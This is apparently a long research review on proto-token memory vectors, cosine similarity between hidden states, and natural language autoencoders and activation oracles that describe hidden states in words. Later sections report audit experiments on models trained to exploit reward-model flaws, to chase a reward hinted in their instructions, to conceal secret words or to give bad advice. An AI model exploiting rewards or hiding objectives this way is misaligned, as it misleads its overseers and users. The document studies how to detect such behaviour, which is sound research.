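*Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) found the same effect with English and Spanish texts. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced all 60 texts in the paper's three main test sets, including the longer ones, which averaged over 200 tokens. GPT-2 reproduced 11 of the 20 shortest and none of the others.

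The 99% threshold is more lenient than it sounds because it is measured under teacher forcing, where the model receives the correct earlier tokens at every step. When a model generates text freely, a wrong token becomes part of the context for everything after it. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to about 99% accuracy and then had the models generate freely. Llama-3.1-8B's output matched the target only 0.4% of the time, because the errors clustered at the first two tokens. They then tried a stricter procedure that adds one token to the text at a time and continues only while accuracy under teacher forcing is 100%. This procedure still reached 1,438 tokens on average, so capacities of this size don't depend on the lenient threshold.

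### What the vector adds

Part of the text comes from the model's knowledge of language. It can predict "time" after "Once upon a" without the vector. Kuratov and colleagues use two measures to separate the vector's contribution from the model's. Token gain is the number of tokens the model predicts correctly with the vector, minus the number it predicts correctly without it. Information gain is how much the vector reduces the total prediction loss, in bits. For example, a vector that raises the probability of the right token from 1/8 to 1/2 contributes 2 bits.

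For Llama-3.1-8B they report these averages:

| Text | Longest text (tokens) | Token gain | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

The vector contributes a similar number of bits in each case, so it can encode more tokens when the text is predictable. For example, 4,800 bits cover 1,600 tokens that need 3 bits each, or 800 tokens that need 6. Each model had its own limit and could reproduce a text perfectly if the text's total loss without the vector was below that limit. Tarasov and colleagues also found that the less predictable a token was for the model, the more training steps it took to add that token, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.59 in four models.

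A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, so an information gain of 4,866 bits is about 7% of that. If a text determines so little of the vector, an enormous number of vectors should produce the same text.

### Many solutions, far apart

Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for each 64-token passage from a set of government reports. Each vector started from a different random point and was trained until the language model Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B could reproduce the passage from it with 100% accuracy. Two vectors for the same passage almost never had a cosine similarity above 0.8. These similarities also overlapped heavily with those between vectors for different passages, so cosine similarity often didn't show whether two vectors would produce the same text.

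Random starting points do not seem to fully explain why the vectors for one text differ. Tarasov and colleagues compared runs that began at exactly the same vector and differed only in the size of the training steps. The solutions for one text were typically 1.5 to 1.6 times as far from each other as from their shared starting point. The average cosine between the directions they had moved in was only 0.04 to 0.24, depending on the model. The solutions were almost equally good, with information gain varying by less than 2%.

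Kuratov and colleagues took 32 vectors that produce the same passage and tested points on the straight line between each pair. In every case they examined, the model made errors at some of these points, so the vectors that work don't fill a simple region either.

As texts get longer, the region around each solution where vectors still reproduce nearly all of the text also shrinks. Tarasov and colleagues measured this on a flat grid spanning the two directions in which a vector had moved most during training. The share of grid points at which the model still predicted more than 90% of the tokens was about 100 times smaller for the longest texts the vector could hold than for the shortest. The grid covers only two directions out of hundreds or thousands, so it can measure how fast the region shrinks but not its full size.

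### Two vectors and a single pass

In Kuratov's method the model still writes one token at a time, and each token helps it predict the next. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed that help. To produce a text of N tokens, they give the frozen model the sequence

e, m, m, …, m

with one copy of a trained vector e and N − 1 copies of a second trained vector m. The output at the first position has to be the first token, the output at the second position the second token, and so on, all in a single run of the model. No output token is fed back in, so an early mistake can't spoil the rest, and 99% accuracy means that 99% of the finished text is right.

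With separate vectors for each text, Llama-3.1-8B produced 724 tokens of book text or 512 tokens of random words this way. Two vectors are necessary. When the researchers trained one vector and repeated it at every position, Llama-3.2-1B got only 45% of the tokens right in two-token texts. The two vectors may have different functions, but it isn't clear what each one does, because either can be shared between as many as 256 texts with enough random restarts. In most of the later experiments, all texts share m and each has its own e.

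The paper then compares distances between the e vectors. The researchers took 50 passages from books and had a language model write ten continuations of each. They trained one vector for each of the first nine continuations and ten vectors from different random starts for the tenth. Vectors for the same continuation were almost always closer in cosine distance than vectors for different ones. Vectors for two continuations of the same passage were also closer than vectors for continuations of different passages.

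Continuations of the same passage tend to resemble each other, which could explain the second result. The researchers therefore compared equally similar pairs of continuations, measuring similarity first by shared words and then with a model of sentence meaning. Vectors were still closer when their texts continued the same passage. The researchers conclude that a vector also encodes something about the context its text might have come from. This is plausible, but two continuations can share a style or narrator that neither measure would detect.

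These findings weaken the case against using distance to measure similarity. Cosine similarity separated same-text from different-text vectors poorly in Kuratov's experiment but well in this one. Sharing m may partly explain the difference, since every e then has to produce its text with the same m, which leaves fewer solutions.

Straight lines between solutions fail here too, but curved ones succeed. For two solutions p and q, Mezentsev and Oseledets trained a third point c so that the model would produce the text all along the curve

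(1 − t)²p + 2t(1 − t)c + t²q, for t from 0 to 1

The curve starts at p, bends towards c and ends at q. The longest such curve was 1.2 times as long as the straight line. A symmetric curve of that length bulges away from the line by about 30% of the distance between its ends, so the detour isn't negligible, although the paper describes it as nearly linear. The tested solutions therefore form a connected but bent region. The paper didn't test curves between single memory vectors like those of Kuratov's team, so those may or may not be connected.

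### Noise, paraphrases and imposed similarities

Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, studied the same pair of vectors in Llama-3.2-1B, stopping training once 90% of the tokens were right. They added noise to e that was between 5% and 100% as long as e. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, and the decline looked similar for all four kinds of noise they tried.

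They also tested whether texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For each text they made nine paraphrases and six versions with typing errors, trained a pair of vectors for every version, and drew the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep close neighbours together. The versions of a text clustered more clearly by their m vectors than by their e vectors. This is weak evidence, because the researchers judged the clusters by eye and t-SNE can distort distances. An experiment by Tarasov and colleagues hints at the opposite. When they put the rest of a book passage into lower case, which hardly changes its meaning, the single vector they were training took a very different path from the point where the case changed.

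Bondarenko's team then tried to give e a meaningful geometry. They first added a penalty to the training loss equal to 1 minus the cosine similarity between e and an embedding of the text from a separate model built to represent meaning. With a small weight on the penalty, the model still produced most texts correctly, but the cosine ended up close to zero. A large weight raised the cosine but ruined the reconstruction.

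In their second attempt, Bondarenko and colleagues required only that the cosines between the e vectors match the cosines between the corresponding meaning embeddings, rather than specifying each vector's position. This applies the idea behind comparing networks by their pairwise similarities as a training target. The match improved significantly and reconstruction stayed accurate.

The second demand is much easier to meet. The researchers trained only six texts at a time, which makes 15 pairs, and the whole set of vectors could still rotate freely. But the texts stayed nearly the same while the researchers changed the similarities between their vectors, so the texts can't have determined those similarities.

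Cherniuk, Sushko and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in practice. Their paper, *CoRoVA*, describes a system that helps a model complete code by giving it other files from the same project, with each piece of code compressed into one input vector. In their first attempt to learn this compression, they trained a memory vector for each piece of code by Kuratov's method, then trained a small network to predict that vector from an ordinary embedding of the code.

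The network could memorise a small set of examples but did not generalise to new ones. Cherniuk and colleagues attribute this to the space of memory vectors, in which the same text can have vectors that are far apart and a small change to a vector often produces a completely different text. They give no figures for either effect. The straight-line experiments suggest one way this could cause the failure. A network trained with squared error to predict one of several distant solutions does best by predicting their average, which may not be a solution itself.

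Cherniuk's team succeeded once they dropped the memory vectors and trained the small network mainly on code completion. On one benchmark, the share of exactly correct completions rose from 58.1% without the other files to 60.6% with compressed versions of them. So a network can learn to produce useful input vectors, as long as it doesn't have to imitate memory vectors.

### The argument against raw distance

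The case for judging vectors by reconstruction can now be stated in four steps:

1. Two vectors can be far apart and make a model produce the same text.
2. Two vectors can be close together and make it produce different texts.
3. A similarity measure tracks content only if vectors with the same content generally score as more alike than vectors with different content.
4. So if a proto-token's content is the text it produces, raw distance is not a reliable guide to content.

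A toy model shows that the cosine between two vectors doesn't determine whether they produce the same text. Suppose a model receives two numbers and writes "yes" if their product is positive and "no" otherwise. The vectors (3, 3) and (−3, −3) have a cosine of −1, but both produce "yes". Their midpoint, (0, 0), produces "no". The vectors (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.998, but the first produces "yes" and the second produces "no".

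The evidence for the first premise is strong, since two teams found distant solutions in several models. The evidence for the second is weaker. Tarasov's grid and Bondarenko's noise test both show accuracy falling as a vector moves, but Cherniuk's team gives no numbers for its claim that small changes often produce a completely different text. The conclusion is worded as "not a reliable guide" because distance is sometimes a good guide, as it was for Mezentsev and Oseledets.

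This argument doesn't need reparametrisation, because the distances between vectors fail to match the differences in their content even when the model, its weights and its coordinates stay the same. The argument does assume that a vector's content is the text it produces. Someone who cares about a different property of the vector, such as how it affects a later answer, could accept all the evidence and still want a different measure.

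To define similarity by reconstruction, let G be a decoder, meaning any fixed procedure that turns a vector into a text, and let s be a measure of similarity between texts that runs from 0 to 1. Then

similarity of u and v = s(G(u), G(v))

If s is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, two vectors are similar when they decode to the same text. For proto-tokens, G is the frozen language model, so the comparison is close to effect distance, except that the output is a whole text instead of the next token.

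The definition ignores how securely a vector holds its text. In the toy model, (3, 3) keeps producing "yes" under any shift shorter than 3, which is 71% of its length. A shift of 0.1, or 3% of its length, can be enough to change the output of (3, 0.1). We can include this by adding noise to both vectors before decoding them:

similarity at noise level α = the average of s(G(u + α|u|r), G(v + α|v|r′))

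where r and r′ are random directions of length 1. At α = 0 this is the first definition. Raising α until a vector's text breaks down measures its tolerance. If we shift (3, 3) and (3, 0.1) by a length of 1 each, in random directions, the first always produces "yes" and the second does so only 53% of the time, so their similarity falls from 1 to 0.53.

The noise reintroduces some geometry because a random direction treats all axes alike. This is safe only where the network's coordinates can't be stretched. The residual stream of an RMSNorm model, which input vectors enter directly, meets this condition. For neurons inside an MLP block, noise that varies in the same way as real activations would be better.

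### Autoencoders trained to have similar neighbours

In some vector spaces, training has made the distance between vectors reflect differences in content. A text autoencoder has an encoder that turns a text into one vector and a decoder that turns the vector back into text. Both are trained on many texts, whereas proto-tokens are found by a separate search for each text. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* recommends SONAR, a model Meta released in 2023 that compresses up to 512 tokens into 1,024 numbers.

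Its decoder is trained to translate text and to restore the original from a version with words missing or altered. Training also aims to bring together the vectors for the same sentence in two languages, and the vectors for a sentence and a recording of it. A proto-token is trained only to reproduce the exact text, so nothing encourages two vectors that produce the same text, or the vectors for two paraphrases, to be close together.

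SONAR vectors tolerate much more change than memory vectors appear to, judging by the experience of Cherniuk's team. In a comment on the review, its author describes an informal test where decoding began to fail once the added noise was more than about half as long as the vector, or once the cosine with the original fell below about 0.9. These figures are consistent, since noise of half the vector's length at right angles to it lowers the cosine to 0.89. The threshold varied a lot with the text. Although nearby vectors decode alike, attempts in the same comments to add and subtract SONAR vectors as if they were meanings mostly failed.

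In SONAR, this smoothness comes with small errors. When the review's author encoded a paragraph and decoded it again, most of it survived almost word for word, but the claim that one can "embed in French and decode in English" became the reverse claim that the vectors "can be decoded into French and encoded into English".

### Objections

Proto-tokens are not ordinary hidden states, which seriously limits the argument. Training can produce vectors that no real text would produce, and the model may behave oddly when given one. Tarasov and colleagues took a vector trained to make Llama-3.1-8B recite a passage, placed it in front of that passage, and gave the model a multiple-choice test on how the passage continues. Adding the vector lowered accuracy from 62% to 41%, although the model could still read the whole passage. On another test, a random vector in the same place lowered accuracy by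 at most about 4 percentage points, so an unfamiliar input isn't enough to explain the larger drop.

When they also removed the text and left only the vector, SmolLM2-1.7B answered 23% of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 37% when it had the text. Guessing would give about 25%. The model could write out each question word for word from its vector but still not answer it. Sastre and Rosá likewise couldn't get a model to do anything with the stored text except repeat it, though they expect fine-tuning to help.

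Ordinary states may hold much less text in an accessible form. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, found that language model embeddings typically contain relatively little information about their input, whereas autoencoders trained to regenerate the input can keep nearly all of it. This is compatible with injectivity, because different inputs can produce states whose differences are too small to use. The capacity of 1,568 tokens therefore shows what an input vector can make a model do, but it is weak evidence about what a typical hidden state contains.

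The two premises could also fail for ordinary states. GPT-2's early states lie on plateaus when they come from real text, so small changes to them may matter less. And if reconstruction means recovering the exact prompt, two different states at the same layer and position can't reconstruct the same prompt, because a model gives each prompt only one state there. Proto-tokens prove that distance can fail as a guide to content, but measuring how often it fails for ordinary states would require a decoder for those states that recovers something less specific than the exact prompt.

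A second worry is that the decoder supplies much of the text. Two vectors may both lead to "Once upon a time" because the model tends to write that anyway. The remedy is to subtract what the model does without the vector, as Kuratov and colleagues do when they measure capacity. Suppose two vectors lead to ten-token texts that agree on seven tokens, and the model would have produced four of those seven with no vector. The vectors then account for agreement on three of the remaining six tokens, so their similarity is 0.5 rather than 0.7.

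However, only part of the decoder's contribution is knowledge of language. Tarasov and colleagues replaced parts of SmolLM2-1.7B with random weights and trained new vectors for each altered model. The intact model could reproduce 335 tokens from one vector. When all its layers had random weights but it kept its original embeddings and unembeddings, it could still reproduce 148. Randomising only the unembedding cut the number to 33. A network with untrained layers can turn a vector into a long, correct text, so correct reconstruction doesn't prove that the vector represents the text in a form the trained model could use.

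Comparing vectors by their texts also requires a measure of similarity between texts, so the original problem may seem to remain. Requiring an exact match avoids the problem but treats a paraphrase as a complete failure. Counting shared words would give SONAR's reversed sentence a high score. The most common alternative is to turn both texts into sentence embeddings and take their cosine, as Mezentsev and Oseledets did in one of their controls, but this relies on cosine similarity again.

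Cosine similarity is less doubtful for sentence embeddings than for hidden states, because developers train sentence embeddings to put similar meanings close together. People can also read two texts and judge whether their score makes sense, which they can't do with two lists of 4,096 numbers. But the right choice of s, the measure of text similarity, depends on the purpose. Someone checking for leaked passwords should require exact characters, while someone checking whether two vectors produce texts with the same opinion should ignore the wording.

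Finally, the result depends on the decoder. A vector trained for one model can't be expected to produce the same text in another, and may not even have the right number of entries. Small technical differences can also change the text. Tarasov and colleagues had vectors with 100% accuracy under teacher forcing, which in theory guarantees that the model will also produce the text when generating freely, but Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-1.4B reproduced only about 70% of it. Training had stopped as soon as the right token was barely ahead of the runner-up, and the software rounds numbers slightly differently when it processes a text token by token instead of all at once. With such small margins, the rounding differences sometimes changed an early token, which caused errors in the rest of the text.

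Requiring the right token to be clearly ahead of the alternatives made the texts more stable. In one version the output was perfect, but the average length that fitted into a vector for Llama-3.1-8B dropped to 700 tokens. A similarity score based on reconstruction should therefore be reported with the decoder model and how it generates text. To learn what a model will do with a vector, we should decode with that model, but to learn what an outsider could extract, we should use the best decoder an outsider could train.

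## Translating a hidden state into words and back

The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, decodes ordinary hidden states without recovering the exact prompt. It consists of two language models. The describer turns a hidden state into a few short paragraphs of English, and the rebuilder estimates the state from those paragraphs alone. The researchers can train both models by measuring how close the rebuilt state is to the original, so they don't need to know what any state means.

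### The describer and the rebuilder

Both models start as copies of the target model, whose hidden states the researchers want to read. The describer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with a special token marking where the vector belongs. The researchers replace that token's embedding with the hidden state, and the describer then writes a description one token at a time.

The rebuilder is cut off after the layer that the original state came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt. A learned matrix and offset convert its hidden state at the last token into an estimate of the state that the original text produced.

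Each autoencoder covers a single layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the target model. The researchers scale all states to length 1 before measuring errors, so the description doesn't have to convey a state's length.

### Training

An untrained describer writes nonsense because it has never received a late-layer state as an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with a warm start, for which they cut off texts at random points, store the target model's state at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each text up to that point. They ask Claude for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. For a history of Korea that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", one of Claude's points was that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed. The describer learns to produce the summary from the state, and the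 rebuilder learns the reverse. Claude receives only the text, not the state, so its summaries are guesses about what the state contains.

The researchers then drop the summaries and train both models on the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt state. The rebuilder learns by ordinary regression. The describer needs reinforcement learning because it affects the error only through the words it samples, and words can't be adjusted by small amounts as numbers can. Suppose it writes four descriptions of one state, with errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.4, so training makes the description with an error of 0.3 more likely and the one with 0.5 less likely.

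Nothing in this objective requires readable text. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore also penalise the describer for drifting away from its earlier writing. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain, the penalty is the KL divergence between the describer's current next-token probabilities and those it had after the warm start. In outline, training maximises

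−(reconstruction error) − β × (KL divergence from the warm-started describer)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a β of 0.01 for autoencoders trained on Qwen3-8B. At that setting, a new way of writing that lowers the error by 0.1 but moves the describer 20 nats from its starting point isn't worth it, because the penalty is 0.2. The warm start and the penalty keep the descriptions in fluent English, but neither checks whether they are true.

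### How good the reconstructions are

After the warm start, the rebuilt states typically explain a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. By the end of training, this score reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The score rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes several times as much training as the last. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 data-centre GPUs.

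Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method and described it in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, an interim report on Qwen3-8B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit this work and an unpublished 2023 proposal by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt. Chalnev's warm start used questions about states and the prediction of nearby tokens instead of summaries. The reward was the cosine similarity between the original and the rebuilt state, which reached about 0.8.

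The two rewards are closely related. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that once both states have the same length, the squared error depends only on their cosine. So although the autoencoder produces text, its training still scores reconstructions by cosine similarity.

A reconstruction cosine also needs a baseline, like any other. Let r be the average cosine between original and rebuilt states, and c the average cosine between unrelated states. If all vectors have length 1, then

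fraction of variance explained = 1 − 2(1 − r)/(1 − c)

With r = 0.8, this is 0.6 if the average cosine between unrelated states is 0, but only 0.2 if it is 0.5. Chalnev's 0.8 therefore can't be compared directly with Anthropic's scores.

Chalnev also tested whether a description identifies its state. For each of 1,000 states, the decoder generated a description, the encoder turned it back into a vector, and Chalnev compared that vector with all 1,000 originals. The closest original was the correct one 95.7% of the time. Descriptions can be specific enough to tell states apart even when the rebuilt vectors differ substantially from the originals.

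### Models that answer questions about a state

Several teams had already trained language models to answer questions about hidden states. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) call such a model an activation oracle. They add states from a target model to the oracle's own states at placeholder tokens, then ask a question in plain English, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

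The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some contain questions about the instructions the target model received, such as what tone to adopt. Others contain yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In a third kind, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the states it received, so researchers can produce these examples from any text without labelling it.

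One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned to play Taboo. Each gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without using the word. The prompts didn't contain the word either, and the oracle had never trained on states from a fine-tuned model. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. An oracle can therefore recover information that isn't in the input text.

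Later work found oracles less useful. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report that the answers are often too vague to be wrong, and that an oracle can seem to succeed by paraphrasing text near the state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) trains oracles on questions chosen to avoid this problem, which improves them modestly.

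Researchers can train an oracle only on questions they know how to answer, and it must generalise from there. The reconstruction objective removes this limit for an autoencoder, which can learn from any hidden state because its reconstruction is compared with the original.

This method also works without a question, which can give the answer away. An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian may say yes because that is a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such a representation in Claude without asking about it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions of its states mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected, and later found, training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. They doubt they would have thought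 of the right question to ask an oracle.

A description may leave out the property a researcher cares about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined the two methods by fine-tuning describers to answer questions. These did better than oracles trained on questions alone, but a simpler preparation, in which the model learns to reproduce the tokens before a state, often worked just as well and took less compute. More reinforcement learning didn't consistently help. So far, the advantage of the reconstruction objective is that it produces descriptions without needing a question, and there is little evidence that it makes a model better at reading states in general.

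Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a shorter account of the oracle research, describes a problem with both methods. A target model may encode several clues that a user is Irish without combining them. An oracle could combine them itself and wrongly report that the target model had inferred this. Linear probes are less likely to cause this error because a single dot product can't do much reasoning.

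### From a rabbit to a mouse

The rebuilder can also turn an edited description into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to test whether descriptions are related to what the target model does next.

Researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and translated its hidden state at the line break into words. The model usually ended the next line with "rabbit". The description already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. Earlier research using a different method had found such planning in Haiku 3.5.

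The experiment then had four steps:

1. The researchers rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. The rebuilder turned the original and the edited description into two vectors.
3. They subtracted the original's vector from the edited one's, which gave a direction Δ from rabbit to mouse.
4. They added Δ to the model's real state h at the line break and let the model write the second line.

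The new state was h + α|h|Δ/|Δ|, where Δ is the difference between the two rebuilt vectors and α is the size of the change as a fraction of the original state's length. Subtracting helps because the rebuilder is imperfect. If error-free rebuilding would give m and r, and the rebuilder adds the same error e to both, the error cancels, since (m + e) − (r + e) = m − r.

With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings and were about equally frequent. One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers report that the intervention works only about half the time. Some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The change is also large, since an α of 0.5 turns the state by about 27 degrees if Δ is at right angles to it.

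The experiment shows that the rebuilder can turn a change in wording into a direction that has a matching effect on the target model. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right about the plan because, as the researchers acknowledge, a vector built from a text that repeatedly mentions mice might make the word "mouse" more likely whatever the model had planned.

A stricter test is to replace the whole state with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but in Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when the autoencoder was trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The test may therefore have failed in Opus because the layer was poorly chosen, although the plan could also be spread over several tokens or poorly reconstructed.

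To address the worry about the word "mouse", the researchers ran another experiment in which the edited text didn't name the answer they wanted. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and added the resulting difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when they added a random vector.

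Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures a belief the model holds before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state clearly influences the choice, but a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs could have the same effect. The behaviour is also fragile, since the researchers couldn't reproduce the original preference for even numbers through Anthropic's public interface.

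### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows everything a hidden state contains, but in some situations researchers know one thing it should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests around such known answers and ran them on the describers at several points during training. A language model grader tried to infer the known answer from the description. Scores improved on all five tests for all three Claude models.

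Some gains were small. On a classification test, the describer for Opus 4.6 went from 83% after the warm start to 86% at the end of training, so nearly all of its score came from imitating Claude's summaries. The Opus describer also did best on four of the five tests, even though its reconstructions explained less variance than those for the two Haiku models. The models differ in other ways, but this is a reason not to use reconstruction scores to compare how informative the descriptions are across models.

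These tests compare autoencoders with each other. A language model that could read the original text would do well on all of them, as the researchers point out. Chalnev made a more demanding comparison, between descriptions and linear probes trained on the same states. These are the percentages of correct answers for states at the last token:

| Question | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
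| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| Is the text in the past tense? | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Is the subject singular or plural? | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| Which language is it? | 99.5 | 50.7 |

The probe was more accurate than the descriptions in every comparison. On the language question, which had two possible answers, the descriptions did no better than guessing, probably because the decoder had been trained only on English. Training it on several languages raised the score to 78.5%. In another test, the target model was given multiplication problems with two-digit answers. A probe could always find the answer's first digit in the state, but the description contained that digit only 52% of the time.

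Chalnev's decoder was a small early version that wrote at most 128 tokens, so Anthropic's describers may lose less information. But probes recovered the missing information from the states, so the descriptions had left it out. If we already know which property to look for, a probe is more reliable than a description and takes less compute.

Descriptions are more useful when we don't know what to look for. Anthropic tested this with a version of Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to behave in dozens of odd ways, such as adding chocolate to recipes. All of these behaviours arose because the model had learned about supposed flaws in the reward models that companies use to score answers in training, and was exploiting them. An automated auditor had to discover this cause. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with descriptions and less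 than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. It could not search the model's training data in either case. The result depended on the layer, because an autoencoder trained on a later one described individual oddities but not their cause.

### Describing the difference between two states

The rhyme experiment turned a difference between two descriptions into a difference between two vectors. Blasi Núñez and colleagues do the reverse by subtracting one hidden state from another and using the describer to translate the result into words.

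Two hidden states often have a high cosine because of what they share, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but their difference is (0, 2) because the first numbers cancel. Subtracting in the other order gives (0, −2), so a description of u − v should mention what u has and v lacks.

This works only if the describer handles sums and differences of states sensibly, even though it was trained only on single states. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with word analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They added the states for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and checked whether the description of the result contained "queen". They tried 30,176 such combinations on the autoencoders Anthropic had released for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The combinations covered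 capitals, currencies, verb forms and other relations.

At the position of the word itself, 80% to 87% of descriptions contained the target word. The two added words appeared less often, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. To check whether a word like "woman" suggests "queen" without any arithmetic, the researchers looked only at analogies where descriptions of the third word alone never mentioned the target. The combined vector still produced the target in 77% to 82% of descriptions. The target disappeared at some other positions, such as the token that names the speaker, where none of the four models produced it.

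The analogies are a weaker test of differences than they seem. Adding two states and subtracting one preserves the part that all states share, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the result still looks like an ordinary state. Subtracting one state from another cancels the shared part, which leaves a kind of vector that the describer was not trained on, as the researchers point out in a later experiment.

### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

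Blasi Núñez and colleagues intend the method mainly for finding out what fine-tuning has changed in a model. They run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtract the original's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's at the same token.

Training a new autoencoder for every fine-tuned model would take a lot of compute, so the researchers first checked whether the original model's autoencoder still works. They measured how far fine-tuning had moved the states in 20 Taboo versions of each model. Their measure, the activation shift, takes the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' states, after scaling them to equal length, and divides it by the variance of the original model's states.

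| Model | Typical shift on Taboo prompts | Change in variance explained, Taboo prompts | Change in variance explained, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

The autoencoders carried over well except in Llama, where reconstruction became much worse on prompts that asked for the secret word. The size of the shift doesn't fully explain this, because Gemma-3-27B also shifted a lot and its reconstruction got only a little worse. Heavier training of the model can make an autoencoder useless. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code.

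The researchers then had the describer put the differences into words, using 20 prompts unrelated to the secret words. For most of the Taboo models, at least one of four descriptions named the secret word at some position. This worked best at positions before the user's message, in the general instructions and the markers around them. The states there are the same whatever the user writes, so an auditor can sometimes find the secret without designing a prompt or having the model generate any tokens. At positions within the user's message, the success rate was mostly below 30%.

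Some of these successes were false alarms. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the results for models with a different secret word, so its appearance for the model whose secret is "book" is weak evidence that the describer detected the secret. Most other secret words appeared much more often in the results for the right model than in those for the others.

Descriptions did less well on models that had been fine-tuned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An automated auditor read the descriptions and guessed what had changed, and a grader scored the guess from 1 to 5. A 2 means the auditor identified the subject of the fine-tuning, according to Karvonen and colleagues, who used the same test for their oracles. The average grade was 1.80 when the auditor could only talk to the models, 2.67 with descriptions of differences, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55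 with the Activation Difference Lens, which combines the logit lens with other tools.

The descriptions may have scored lower because of the style the describer learned in training. They usually opened with the genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned financial advice only in passing. The auditor treated the part that recurred in every description as the main finding.

Further training on differences helped one of the two models much more than the other. This training used six Taboo models and a set of analogies, and added a bonus to the reconstruction reward whenever a description contained the right word. On seven Taboo models with other secret words, the success rate rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Because the bonus requires known answers, this version differs less from an oracle than the original autoencoder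 did.

### What a description adds to a cosine score

The activation shift is a cosine score in another form. If the cosine between the two states is s and the average cosine between unrelated states is c, the shift is 2(1 − s)/(1 − c). Subtracting half the shift from 1 gives (s − c)/(1 − c), the baseline-adjusted cosine that some researchers use to compare layers. Two unrelated states have an average shift of 2, because the squared distance between two random points averages twice the variance, although Blasi Núñez and colleagues describe a shift of 1 as comparable to the typical spread between neutral prompts.

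On this scale, Llama's shift of 0.72 on Taboo prompts corresponds to an adjusted cosine of 0.64, which means that fine-tuning moved the states a good part of the way towards being unrelated to the originals. A description of the difference can name the hidden word, whereas the cosine would be the same for a model that hides "moon" and one that hides "snow" if their states had moved equally far.

The description doesn't show how large the difference is. The describer receives every vector scaled to the same length, so (0, 2) and (0, 0.002) are the same input. If two states differ only by rounding errors, it will still produce a fluent account of how they differ. A description of a difference should therefore be reported with the difference's size, either as a distance with a baseline or as an effect distance.

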